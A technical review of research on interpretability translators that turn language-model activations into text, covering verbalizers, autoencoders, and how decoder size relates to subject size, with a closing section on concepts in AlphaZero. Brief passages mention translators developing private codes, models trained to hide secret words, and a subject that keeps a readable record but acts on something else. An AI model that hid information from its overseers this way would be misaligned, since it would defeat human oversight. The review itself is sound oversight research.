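The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations instead of answering questions. Šekrst and Geld explain that the verbalizer, which writes the description, is a full copy of the subject model. It receives the activation in place of a word's vector, along with a fixed prompt to explain what the activation means, and writes four or five short fragments. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a linear map turns its final state into an estimate of the original activation.

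Both models train to make that guess as close as possible. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the guess, the reward, which ignores their lengths, is

$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(h, \hat{h}))$$

This is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, −2 if they are at right angles and −4 if they are opposite. A guess with a cosine of 0.9 gets −0.2. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output is a choice of words, which training can't adjust by small amounts. In the version that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes, the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

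Nothing in this reward requires the descriptions to be in English, or to mean what they appear to mean. The two models could get a perfect score with a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train both models on activations paired with summaries, written by Claude, of the text up to that point. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbalizer for moving away from the way it wrote after that warm start. It therefore maximises

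$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where π gives the verbalizer's current probabilities for each next word, π<sub>0</sub> gives its probabilities after the warm start, KL measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

General language models therefore contribute in two ways, as the verbalizer's starting point and through Claude's summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an online post, tested how much the starting point matters. A description counted as implausible if, for example, it claimed that a baking recipe was about dogs. When the verbalizer started from implausible descriptions, reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible ones only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When it started from plausible ones, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. In these experiments, the reward for rebuilding activations did very little to make descriptions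 plausible, and most of their plausibility came from the warm start.

Anthropic, however, reports that its autoencoders' descriptions became more informative during training. The post's experiments may have been too small to show this, and the doubts it raises about the method apply only if its results hold at larger scale.

### Taking the translator apart

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest to measuring what each part of a translator contributes. In its main setup, the subject is Llama-3.1-8B and the decoder is Qwen3-4B, which comes from a different company. An adapter with about 241 million parameters turns each activation into 64 vectors that take the place of words in Qwen's input.

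Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that led up to the activation. In the second, the adapter and a small set of added weights in the decoder train together on about 950,000 questions and answers, with the same kind of objective as LatentQA. The researchers then compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts:

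| Version | What the decoder receives | Decoder tuned on questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | Only the question | No | Poor, especially on facts |
| Random adapter | The question and meaningless vectors | No | No better than the decoder alone |
| First stage only | The question and the output of an adapter trained to reproduce text | No | Modest improvement |
| Tuned decoder alone | Only the question | Yes | Much better on classification, still weak on facts and summaries |
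| Full system | The question and the output of a fully trained adapter | Yes | Best on facts and summaries |

Another version was trained on activations paired with the wrong texts. It is a useful control because it can learn what answers usually look like but can't learn to read the activations. The paper, though, draws its conclusions from the other five versions.

Tuning the decoder seems to teach it the task, while the adapter supplies what is specific to the activation. The result for the tuned decoder alone is also a reason for caution about classification tests. A question like "What is the trigger for the speaker's current emotional state?" already implies that the speaker is in some emotional state, and a decoder trained on thousands of similar questions can produce a reasonable answer without any activation.

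What the decoder learns also carries over to other subject models. The researchers tuned the Qwen decoder on Llama's activations, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for activations from Qwen itself. This gave an overall BERTScore of 0.347, as good as the 0.344 from training everything for Qwen. In the other direction, from Qwen to Llama, the score was 0.346, compared with 0.369 for full training. So most of what the decoder learned was how to answer questions in general rather than anything specific to one model's activations.

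### Wording an answer or understanding an activation

The adapter may interpret the activations, leaving the decoder only to put the result into words. The success of Huang and colleagues' linear encoder suggests this, as does the ease with which a tuned decoder moves from one subject to another. If so, a translator would use its general knowledge for little more than phrasing. One could then build a narrow reader, have a general model phrase its output, and check the reader separately.

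But the experiment with the missing parts shows only that both parts are necessary, not which of them works out what the activation means. A decoder without an adapter has no information about the activation, so it has to fail on facts whether its usual job is wording or interpretation. Similarly, a radiologist can't make a diagnosis without the X-ray, even though the X-ray machine doesn't do the diagnosing.

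The decoder seems to do some of the interpreting. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested its translator on texts that included a news report that Syria, under pressure to leave Lebanon, had pulled its security forces out of several places there. The translator's answer was that Lebanese security forces were moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees. The decoder appears to have received something like "Lebanon", "security forces" and "moving", and made a plausible news story out of them. Errors like this were typical. Two language models graded a sample of answers to factual questions. One rated 64% of the answers at least partly right about the topic but only 30% at least partly right about the details, and the other rated 70% and 24%.

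General knowledge did harm here, but it might also make other translations succeed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the word that completes the analogy, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The third word alone can't explain this, because even in analogies where its activation never led to the answer by itself, the combined activation did so 77% to 82% of the time.

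The verbalizer had trained only on single activations, so this is good evidence that its words depend on the direction of the vector. But it's unclear where the word "queen" comes from. The combined activation may be very close to the subject's own activation for "queen". Or it may only represent something royal and something female, and the verbalizer supplies the word because it knows what a female monarch is called.

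The division of labour between reader and decoder may also not be fixed. In the second stage of *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the adapter and decoder train together and are scored only on their joint performance. If the decoder can interpret vague input, the adapter's output doesn't need to be as precise. With a weaker decoder, the adapter might learn to do more of the interpreting, if it has the capacity. So examining the parts of a trained translator can show how that translator works, but not how much general knowledge the task requires.

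When the decoder starts as a copy of the subject, as in an oracle, it already uses the same vectors for the same things. It may therefore read them well because they're familiar, not because it has much general knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that models explain their own computations better than other models' computations. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, however, translators that read another model's activations did nearly as well as those that read their own, so familiarity may matter less when researchers train a good adapter.

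### An experiment that would separate them

Removing the decoder's knowledge of a subject while leaving its command of language alone would be more informative than removing whole parts of the decoder. An invented game whose rules no existing model has encountered would make this possible. Suppose the player with more towers is ahead. Researchers train a subject model to play the game and find where its activations record how many towers each player has. They then make two decoders from the same language model, training one on texts that explain the rules and the other on equally long texts about something else. They also train both decoders to answer questions about activations, but never about activations from the game.

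The researchers then ask each decoder which player is ahead and allow only the answers "red" and "blue". Both decoders can already produce these words, so if the one with knowledge of the rules does better, its advantage can't come from being better at wording answers.

It might do better for the wrong reason, though, by recovering the position from the activation and working out who is ahead. To rule this out, the researchers take positions in which red has more towers and overwrite the subject's record so that blue has more. They also check that the subject then plays as if blue were ahead. The possible roles of general knowledge now lead to different results:

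| What the decoder's knowledge of the game does | Decoder without the rules | Decoder with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because general knowledge only helps with wording | "Blue" | "Blue" |
| Helps it interpret what the subject represents | No better than guessing | "Blue" |
| Lets it work out the answer for itself | No better than guessing | "Red" |

The result will probably depend on the layer. In an early layer, the subject may represent only the towers, so a decoder that doesn't know what towers are for couldn't tell who is ahead. In a later layer, the subject may directly represent that blue is ahead, perhaps in the same way it represents a football team being ahead. A decoder that has never encountered the rules might then read the answer easily.

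Half of a simpler version already exists in PersonaQA, where oracles that hadn't trained on the invented biographies did poorly. If researchers trained an oracle's decoder on the same biographies and its accuracy rose, it could be understanding the activations better or reciting what it had learned about Ahmed Hassan. Overwriting the subject model's record of Hassan's country, as in the game, would show which.

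If knowledge of the game or the biographies helped with interpretation, a translator would need some of the subject model's knowledge of that topic. Current oracles know about many topics because researchers build them from general language models, the easiest source of a decoder that can put answers into words.

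## How translator size relates to the size of the model being read

Researchers can choose a decoder's size more easily than they can control what it knows, but most work on verbalizers doesn't vary the size. Karvonen et al. and Huang et al. each build the decoder from a copy of the subject model, so the two are always the same size. Two other papers attach decoders of different sizes to the same subject model, and a third compares a model's descriptions of its own features with those of a much larger model.

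### Decoders of different sizes on one subject

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* kept Llama-3.1-8B as the subject and used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as decoders. Each decoder received one activation through an adapter and answered questions about the text that produced it, which was at most 64 tokens long. The loss is the same kind as in LatentQA, measured on held-out questions. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the decoder's answer.

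To compare steps of different sizes, one can divide the fall in loss by the number of times the decoder doubled in size:

$$\text{gain per doubling} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{\log_2 (N_2 / N_1)}$$

Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is 2.74 doublings and lowered the loss by 0.278, a gain of about 0.10 per doubling.

| Decoder parameters | Loss | Gain per doubling from the row above | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
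|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.917 | – | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| 4 billion | 1.639 | 0.102 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| 8 billion | 1.563 | 0.075 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| 14 billion | 1.505 | 0.072 | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The smallest decoder typically gave each correct token a probability of about 15%, and the largest about 22%. These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs. Five runs on a smaller dataset had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0012.

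The step up to the subject's size, 8 billion parameters, and the step beyond it produced almost the same gain per doubling of decoder size. If a translator had to match its subject's size, one might expect large gains up to that point and small ones after it. Four decoders are too few to rule out a small change there. The paper also lists decoders with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but its size comparison stops at 14 billion.

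The paper's discussion of these results wrongly describes the 8B decoder as worse than the 4B decoder on every measure of answer quality. Its table shows the 8B decoder ahead on three of the four measures and behind by 0.001 on the other, BERTScore.

Decoder size mattered most for questions about specific facts. It also helped with summaries but hardly affected classification. Larger decoders may extract finer detail from an activation, or they may fill in missing details from their own knowledge. For example, one test text describes Bacqueville as a commune in Normandy in northern France, and the question is which country it is in. A decoder that recovers only "commune in Normandy" can still answer "France" by using geography learned in training, and larger models tend to learn more geography.

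*Faithful Activation Verbalization* partly separates these two abilities. Its decoder tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation without seeing any questions. A fixed model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone and grades the answers against the original text on a scale from 0 to 1. A large decoder therefore can't score better just by being better at answering questions, although it can still fill gaps in the reconstruction with good guesses.

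Decoders of 0.6, 4, 8 and 24 billion parameters read the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and reconstruction improved steadily with size. After ordinary training, the three smaller decoders scored 0.348, 0.389 and 0.458 overall. The score rose by about 0.015 per doubling in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and by 0.069 for the doubling from 4 to 8 billion.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the sudden jump. The two smallest decoders are Qwen models, while the 8B decoder is Llama-3.1-8B, the same model as the subject, so it already shares the subject's representations. But the 24B decoder is from a third family, Mistral, and did best, so shared representations can't explain the whole trend either. The researchers leave a systematic study of larger decoders to future work. They also noticed that larger decoders memorised the training texts more readily, which made training more sensitive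 to its settings.

### Subjects of different sizes

If more capable subjects are harder to translate, the same decoder should do worse on larger ones. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested this by training Qwen3-4B as the decoder separately for each of four subjects.

| Subject | Loss | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.679 | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.639 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
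| Gemma-3-12B | 1.659 | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.584 | 0.299 | 0.377 |

The largest subject, with more than eight times as many parameters as the decoder, was the easiest to read. But these models come from three families and differ in much more than size. For example, Llama was easier to read than the larger Gemma model. The fairest comparison is between the two Gemma models, where tripling the subject's size lowered the loss by 0.020.

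*Faithful Activation Verbalization* found that the decoder's size relative to the subject's had little effect in either direction. After ordinary training, its 4B decoder scored 0.389 on the 8B Llama subject and 0.411 on a 24B Mistral subject. The 0.6B decoder scored 0.348 and 0.325, respectively, and 0.409 and 0.410 after one further round of training.

These results are encouraging for finding out what text a large model is processing, but they provide much less evidence about whether concepts get harder to translate as models grow. Every subject model processed the same kind of short text, and the questions were about that text. A larger subject may store far more information about Normandy than a smaller one, but the questions didn't test this. A single activation in a larger subject may also hold a more complete record of the text, which would make this test easier.

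### A model's own explanations and a larger model's

Early methods didn't train a translator. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the explanation of single neurons by having a language model describe the inputs that activate them. The explaining model works from examples of text, so it doesn't have to interpret activations directly. In 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE inserted an activation into a language model's processing of a prompt and had the model put it into words. The model has to interpret the inserted activation without being trained to do so.

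Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve that problem. When *Faithful Activation Verbalization* had models read their own activations, SelfIE scored 0.120 with the 8B model and 0.044 with the 24B model, while Patchscopes scored 0.027 and 0.017. Trained verbalizers on the same models scored above 0.4. The paper adapted SelfIE and Patchscopes to answer questions directly, so the original versions might do better.

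*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared language models of different sizes, each trained to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature is a direction in Llama's activation space, found by a sparse autoencoder, and had an existing description of what activates it. The models were trained to produce this description when given the direction. If an explaining model's activation vectors had a different number of dimensions from Llama's, a linear projection converted the direction to match.

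Each model was tested on new features, and another language model scored its descriptions by comparing them with the existing ones. Each model was also tested on whole activations, which it had never trained on. Here the score is the correlation between how strongly the described direction is present in various texts and how strongly one would expect it to be present from the description. Both scores are out of 100.

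| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70B model, almost nine times as large as the subject, did worse than the subject. It came close on new features, but only when the researchers first trained the projection to map the subject's activations onto the 70B model's activations for the same text. On whole activations, it did worse than the untrained 8B model, although SelfIE's figure is slightly high because it uses the best of five attempts. Other 8B versions of Llama did about as well as the subject on features. Having internal representations similar to the subject's improved performance.

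The 70B model's disadvantage doesn't establish that larger models are worse translators, because much of it may come from the projection. Pre-training the projection raised the model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The researchers also trained both the 70B model and the projection only through low-rank updates, a method that saves compute by restricting how weights can change. The same method worked well when Llama-3.1-8B explained its own activations, but that setup didn't need a projection.

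A better adapter might therefore remove most of the advantage of self-explanation. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, where the adapter has its own stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B reading its own activations had a ROUGE-L of 0.286 and a BERTScore of 0.379. The paper mainly compares this with its 4B decoder, which has half as many parameters and scored 0.274 and 0.369. Qwen3-8B is a fairer comparison because it is about the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored 0.283 and 0.368. Qwen3-14B did slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.296 and 0.388. So a larger model from another family can outperform a model reading its own activations, at least when the task is to recover text.

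Copies may still be better at recovering precise facts. The copies of Llama and of the 12B Gemma model had a fairly consistent advantage over the shared 4B decoder on this task, while results for classification and summaries were mixed. However, both copies were larger than the shared decoder.

A translator can also need less training when it is familiar with the model it reads. Li and colleagues found that after training on 1,024 features from each layer, 0.8% of the full training set, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing new features of itself. Qwen3-8B, describing the same features, reached only 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

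The researchers also tested explanations of what a model does, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know. In one task, the subject model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model predicts whether the answer changes and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers exactly 64.0% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's 54.1% of the time. In another task, the researchers add text such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explaining model predicts what the subject would answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4% on itself, and Llama scored 58.1% on Qwen.

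The two models are about the same size in both tasks, so the results support the value of similarity but can't show the effect of size. The task with hints also provides no activations. A copy of Qwen can do well on it by working out what it would answer itself, which will often match the subject's answer. This is useful for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't involve reading an internal state.

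### What else changes with the decoder

A larger decoder is a better language model even without an activation. If researchers train two decoders of each size on the same questions, one with activations and one without, the difference in loss at each size, Δ = *L*<sub>without</sub> − *L*<sub>with</sub>, estimates the usable information that Xu and colleagues define.

In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, *L*<sub>with</sub> fell by 0.134 as the decoder grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters. If *L*<sub>without</sub> also fell by 0.134, the larger decoder got no more from the activation and was only better at predicting what answers look like. If *L*<sub>without</sub> stayed the same, the whole improvement depended on the activation. The paper tests a decoder without activations, but not at every size, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

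Even a rising Δ wouldn't prove that a larger decoder reads more of an activation. In the Bacqueville example, the activation might convey "Normandy" equally well to both decoders, while only the larger one has learned which country Normandy is in. Receiving the activation would then lower the larger decoder's loss more, even though both decoders read the same information from it.

Some tests limit how well a decoder can do with knowledge alone. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) used models that each hide one of twenty secret words. Without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all twenty words, so an oracle of any size can be right at most one time in twenty on average. The models being read had between 8 and 27 billion parameters, but each oracle read its own base model, so the size ratio didn't vary.

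A translator could also take a shortcut by reconstructing the input text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three models with different secret words started from the same base model and received the same user message. A translator that only reconstructed this message couldn't tell which secret word each model had. If larger translators scored higher on tests like these, that would be much stronger evidence that size helps a translator read activations.

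*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains language models to describe sparse autoencoder features, reports that larger Gemma models generally scored higher when trained on the same 12,000 examples. Scores also tended to be higher for features from earlier layers, which the paper connects to the amount of computation left after the feature enters the model. If that's right, a decoder may benefit both from extra knowledge and from extra layers, which give it more steps to interpret a vector.

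A more basic limitation is that almost all of these tests have answers that people or language models can write down from ordinary text. A decoder that learned from human writing already has words for "security forces" or "a film review". The tests therefore show how decoder size affects the recovery of familiar content, but not how large a decoder must be to explain a concept absent from its training data.

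### Adapters, data and better training

A small decoder takes much less compute to train. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compared a 12B Gemma model reading its own activations with a 4B decoder reading the same 12B model's activations. Across both training stages, each pass through the data took 33.6 GPU-hours for the 12B decoder and 14.3 for the 4B decoder. The researchers saved the activations beforehand, so they didn't have to keep the 12B model in memory while training the smaller decoder. The smaller decoder's loss was 0.059 higher, but the two models divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

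A larger adapter might compensate for a smaller decoder, but the results are mixed. Enlarging one type of adapter from 163 million to 399 million parameters slightly raised the loss, from 1.682 to 1.686. An adapter of another type, with over a billion parameters, had the highest loss, 1.741. The best version had a 241-million-parameter adapter, but its decoder also had four times as many trainable parameters as the decoders used with other adapters of its type. The versions also differed in other settings, such as learning rates, so adapter size may not explain the differences in loss. Still, it seems that an adapter needs enough capacity to convert the activation and that extra capacity helps little.

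More training data helped more consistently. The same translator improved as the researchers raised the number of questions from 200,000 to 951,000. A 4B decoder trained on roughly half the full set had a loss of about 1.843, compared with 1.639 in the main experiment. If most of that difference comes from the data, doubling the data lowered the loss more than going from a 4B to a 14B decoder. But the two runs may have differed in other ways, and their losses may not be exactly comparable.

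Training data also has diminishing returns. When Huang and colleagues trained their system on web text, the concepts in its linear encoder became easier to interpret, but the improvement began to level off after about 100 million tokens. The system needed 36 million tokens to match LatentQA on questions about users.

The largest improvement without a larger decoder came from a different training method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. The decoder first learns to reconstruct text in the usual way. It then writes eight reconstructions of each activation, which receive the reward

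$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

*G* measures how well Qwen3-32B can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the general meaning, and *D* measures the same for a question about a detail. *A* measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the original. If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", there is one match and five entries in total, so *A* = 2 × 1/5 = 0.4.

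Training then contrasts a high-scoring reconstruction *z*<sup>+</sup> with a low-scoring one *z*<sup>−</sup> of the same activation *h*:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_0(z^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_0(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here π gives the current decoder's probabilities, π<sub>0</sub> gives its probabilities before this round of training, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the better reconstruction becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Training a 4B decoder only on the better reconstructions barely changed its score for general meaning, from 0.254 to 0.257, but one round of training that contrasted them with the worse ones raised it to 0.334.

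Several rounds changed which decoders did best:

| Subject | Decoder | After ordinary training | After several contrast rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.458 | 0.608 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.520 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.638 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.473 | 0.587 |

The 4B decoder overtook both self-explainers, including one six times its size. Even the 0.6B decoder slightly outperformed a LatentQA decoder that was built from the 24B subject and scored 0.516 without this extra training. So the training method can matter more than a large difference in size.

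These gains may partly reflect the judge's preferences. Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards *G* and *D* and produced the final scores, and the small decoders that gained most belong to the same family. These decoders may have learned to write reconstructions that help Qwen3-32B guess correctly. The researchers found that its grades correlated at about 0.88 with those of both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, so its grading is unlikely to be purely idiosyncratic. But this doesn't test whether another model could use the reconstructions equally well.

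The reconstructions also got more repetitive. For the 4B decoder on Llama, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. On new summaries of patients, the version of Llama that reads itself got worse at recovering the patient's sex. Its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.70, which is what the model that answered the questions scored with no reconstruction at all. The decoder had apparently become better at conveying what its rewards measured, while losing some information that they rarely measured.

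Better training doesn't always bring large gains. Bauer and colleagues improved activation oracles in four ways and describe the capability gains as marginal, although the oracles became easier to use.

### Training the subject to be readable

All the methods above leave the subject as it is. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* changes the subject so that a small translator can find chosen content more easily. While the subject learns to predict text, small linear classifiers attached to one of its layers learn to identify designated content, such as whether a certain word appears in the text. The subject's parameters θ and the classifiers' parameters φ train together to minimise

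$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

*L*<sub>LM</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting text, *L*<sub>φ</sub> is the classifiers' loss on the correct labels *y*, and *w* sets how much readability counts. Training therefore pushes the subject to keep the designated content in a form that a linear classifier can read. After training, the researcher discards these classifiers and fits new probes to check that the content is also readable by classifiers that weren't trained with the subject.

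In a small artificial setting, new probes recovered all the designated content from the model being read, and that model's loss on text rose by only 0.001. New natural language autoencoders trained on this model also described the content correctly almost every time. Autoencoders trained on ordinary models in the same setting had developed private codes in all five runs, meaning that their reconstructions depended on false statements.

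Results on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, were less complete. With 64 designated words, new probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. The loss on text rose by about 0.010, within the uncertainty of the estimate. With 512 words and a larger weight on readability, probes did equally well, but the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20. A new verbalizer stated the designated content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, so a language model may fail to state content correctly even when a linear probe can easily find it.

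Results depend heavily on the details of the training objective. In an earlier version with 512 words, the classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a rare word was absent, and new probes found nothing. Giving more weight to rare cases fixed this. Another approach trained the subject to make its activations resemble a translator's reconstructions. The activations lost readable content that newly trained probes couldn't recover, so in effect the subject became easier to reconstruct by representing less.

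The method could let developers use much smaller translators for concepts they care about, perhaps including whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault. But like a probe, it works only for concepts that people can name and label. Making content readable also doesn't ensure that the subject uses it. A subject could keep an accurate, readable record of the diamond's location and still base its outputs on something else.

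### Whether there is a scaling law for the required ratio

There doesn't appear to be any published scaling law for how large a translator must be relative to the model it reads. Li and colleagues leave the effect of the explaining model's capacity to future work, and the experiments that do vary size cover only a few combinations.

Such a law would need a standard of faithfulness. If *E*(*N<sub>T</sub>*, *N<sub>S</sub>*) is the error of the best translator with *N<sub>T</sub>* parameters on a subject with *N<sub>S</sub>*, and ε is the largest acceptable error, the required size is

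$$N_T^*(N_S) = \min\{N_T : E(N_T, N_S) \le \varepsilon\}$$

The simplest law is that this size scales as *N<sub>S</sub>*<sup>α</sup>. If α is 0, one translator is large enough for every subject. If α is 1, the translator must stay at a fixed fraction of the subject's size, as in Christiano's illustration of a translator with 0.1% of the subject's complexity. If α is greater than 1, the translator must eventually be larger than the subject.

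The existing data can't determine α. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests different decoders on one subject model and one decoder on different subjects, but the only two subjects from the same family are the Gemma models. With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, the loss was 0.020 lower for the 12B Gemma model than for the 4B one. If doubling the decoder's size also lowers the loss by 0.07 to 0.10 for these subjects, a decoder about 13% to 17% smaller than Qwen3-4B could read the 12B model as well as Qwen3-4B reads the 4B one. Taken literally, this result would make α negative, meaning that more capable models would need smaller translators.

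That may be true for recovering short texts, but it shouldn't be applied to everything a model represents, because the questions in these tests stay equally hard as the subject grows. To estimate α for the concepts that matter most, researchers would need to test several sizes of decoder on several subjects from one family, with questions about what each subject has learned that the smaller ones haven't. They would also need a way to check the answers, which is easiest where a model outperforms people but its results can still be tested.

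## Evidence from models that outperform people: chess and biology

In chess and parts of biology, models already outperform people, and researchers can still check much of what the models find. A translator there may have to read a concept that people already have, such as king safety, from a chess model that plays better than any person, or convey a concept that people lack. Success at the first task is only weak evidence about the second, because people can supply labels only for concepts they already have.

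### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network estimates how a game will end and how promising each move is, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. With the search, AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on AlphaZero's network alone. Programmers had already written many chess concepts as functions that compute a value from the board, so nobody had to label positions by hand. Some of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, whose evaluation function has parts for threats, mobility, king safety and the like. The researchers also wrote 116 functions of their own for more specific patterns, such as a pawn pinned to its king.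 They took positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 of these positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

A layer of the network has 16,384 activations, so a probe has 16,385 parameters, and a penalty during training pushes most of them to zero. The network has more than 20 million weights, over a thousand times as many as the probe has parameters. For concepts with a numerical value, the score is *r*², the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

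The researchers trained separate probes for each of 20 layers and for many points in AlphaZero's million-step training. One complex concept they tested was Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all the others. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that probes for this score reached an *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. For many concepts, the probes became much more accurate at around 32,000 steps. The probes' accuracy typically rose over the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth.

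For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training must have put the information in a form that a linear probe can use. This supports the claim that a weak translator can rely on computation the subject model has already done. AlphaZero is a better test of that claim than a language model, which might represent human concepts only because it learned from human writing.

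A second training run produced a very similar pattern of concepts, but the runs differed more in how they played. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs strongly preferred one standard reply, and the other two strongly preferred another.

### Where the probes failed

Probes never predicted some concepts well, and many of these involved pawns. The penalty that limits each probe to a few activations may be responsible, because a position usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a few activations may not be enough to capture them all.

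Probes could read other concepts in early layers but much less well in later ones. As AlphaZero got stronger, probes for Stockfish's measure of threats first improved and then got worse. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a non-linear form. Its assessment of threats may also have moved away from Stockfish's, as one would expect if a stronger model's concepts diverge from human ones. The probes can't distinguish these explanations.

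The largest errors had a clearer cause. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out an imminent capture because Stockfish's search will find it, while AlphaZero's network seems to account for some upcoming moves without search. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's assessment, although it was trained on Stockfish's scores.

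This is encouraging because a direct translator's output should differ from its labels when the subject model represents something the labels leave out. A more flexible probe might have learned to match Stockfish even in these positions, as a human simulator would.

When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six of Stockfish's concepts, "imbalance" received almost no weight, although probes could read it from early layers. AlphaZero may therefore not use imbalance directly in its evaluation.

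The probes also left much of the network unexplained. Since scores stopped rising halfway through the network, the later layers must either choose moves or compute things outside the list of concepts. The researchers split the later layers' activations into components without using labels, but couldn't explain most of the components. A translator limited to known concepts explained least about the layers closest to AlphaZero's decisions.

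### Finding concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in those later layers. They represented a concept as a direction in activation space, as a linear probe does, but replaced human labels with the results of AlphaZero's search. For each position, the search prefers one continuation and rejects others. If AlphaZero prefers a continuation because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present there. The researchers therefore looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

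$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

where *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is the activation at step *t* of the preferred continuation and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

They first checked that the optimisation method could find known concepts from labelled positions. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the required inequalities held in 99% of test cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme could improve the network's play on puzzles with that theme, so the network uses some of these vectors.

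The researchers then used three filters to narrow the search for new concepts. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to exclude simple ideas learned early in training.

Next, the researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. To check that it had learned the concept and not just better chess, they compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Many of these may have been familiar ideas or ideas that applied to only one position, but some may have been too hard to teach.

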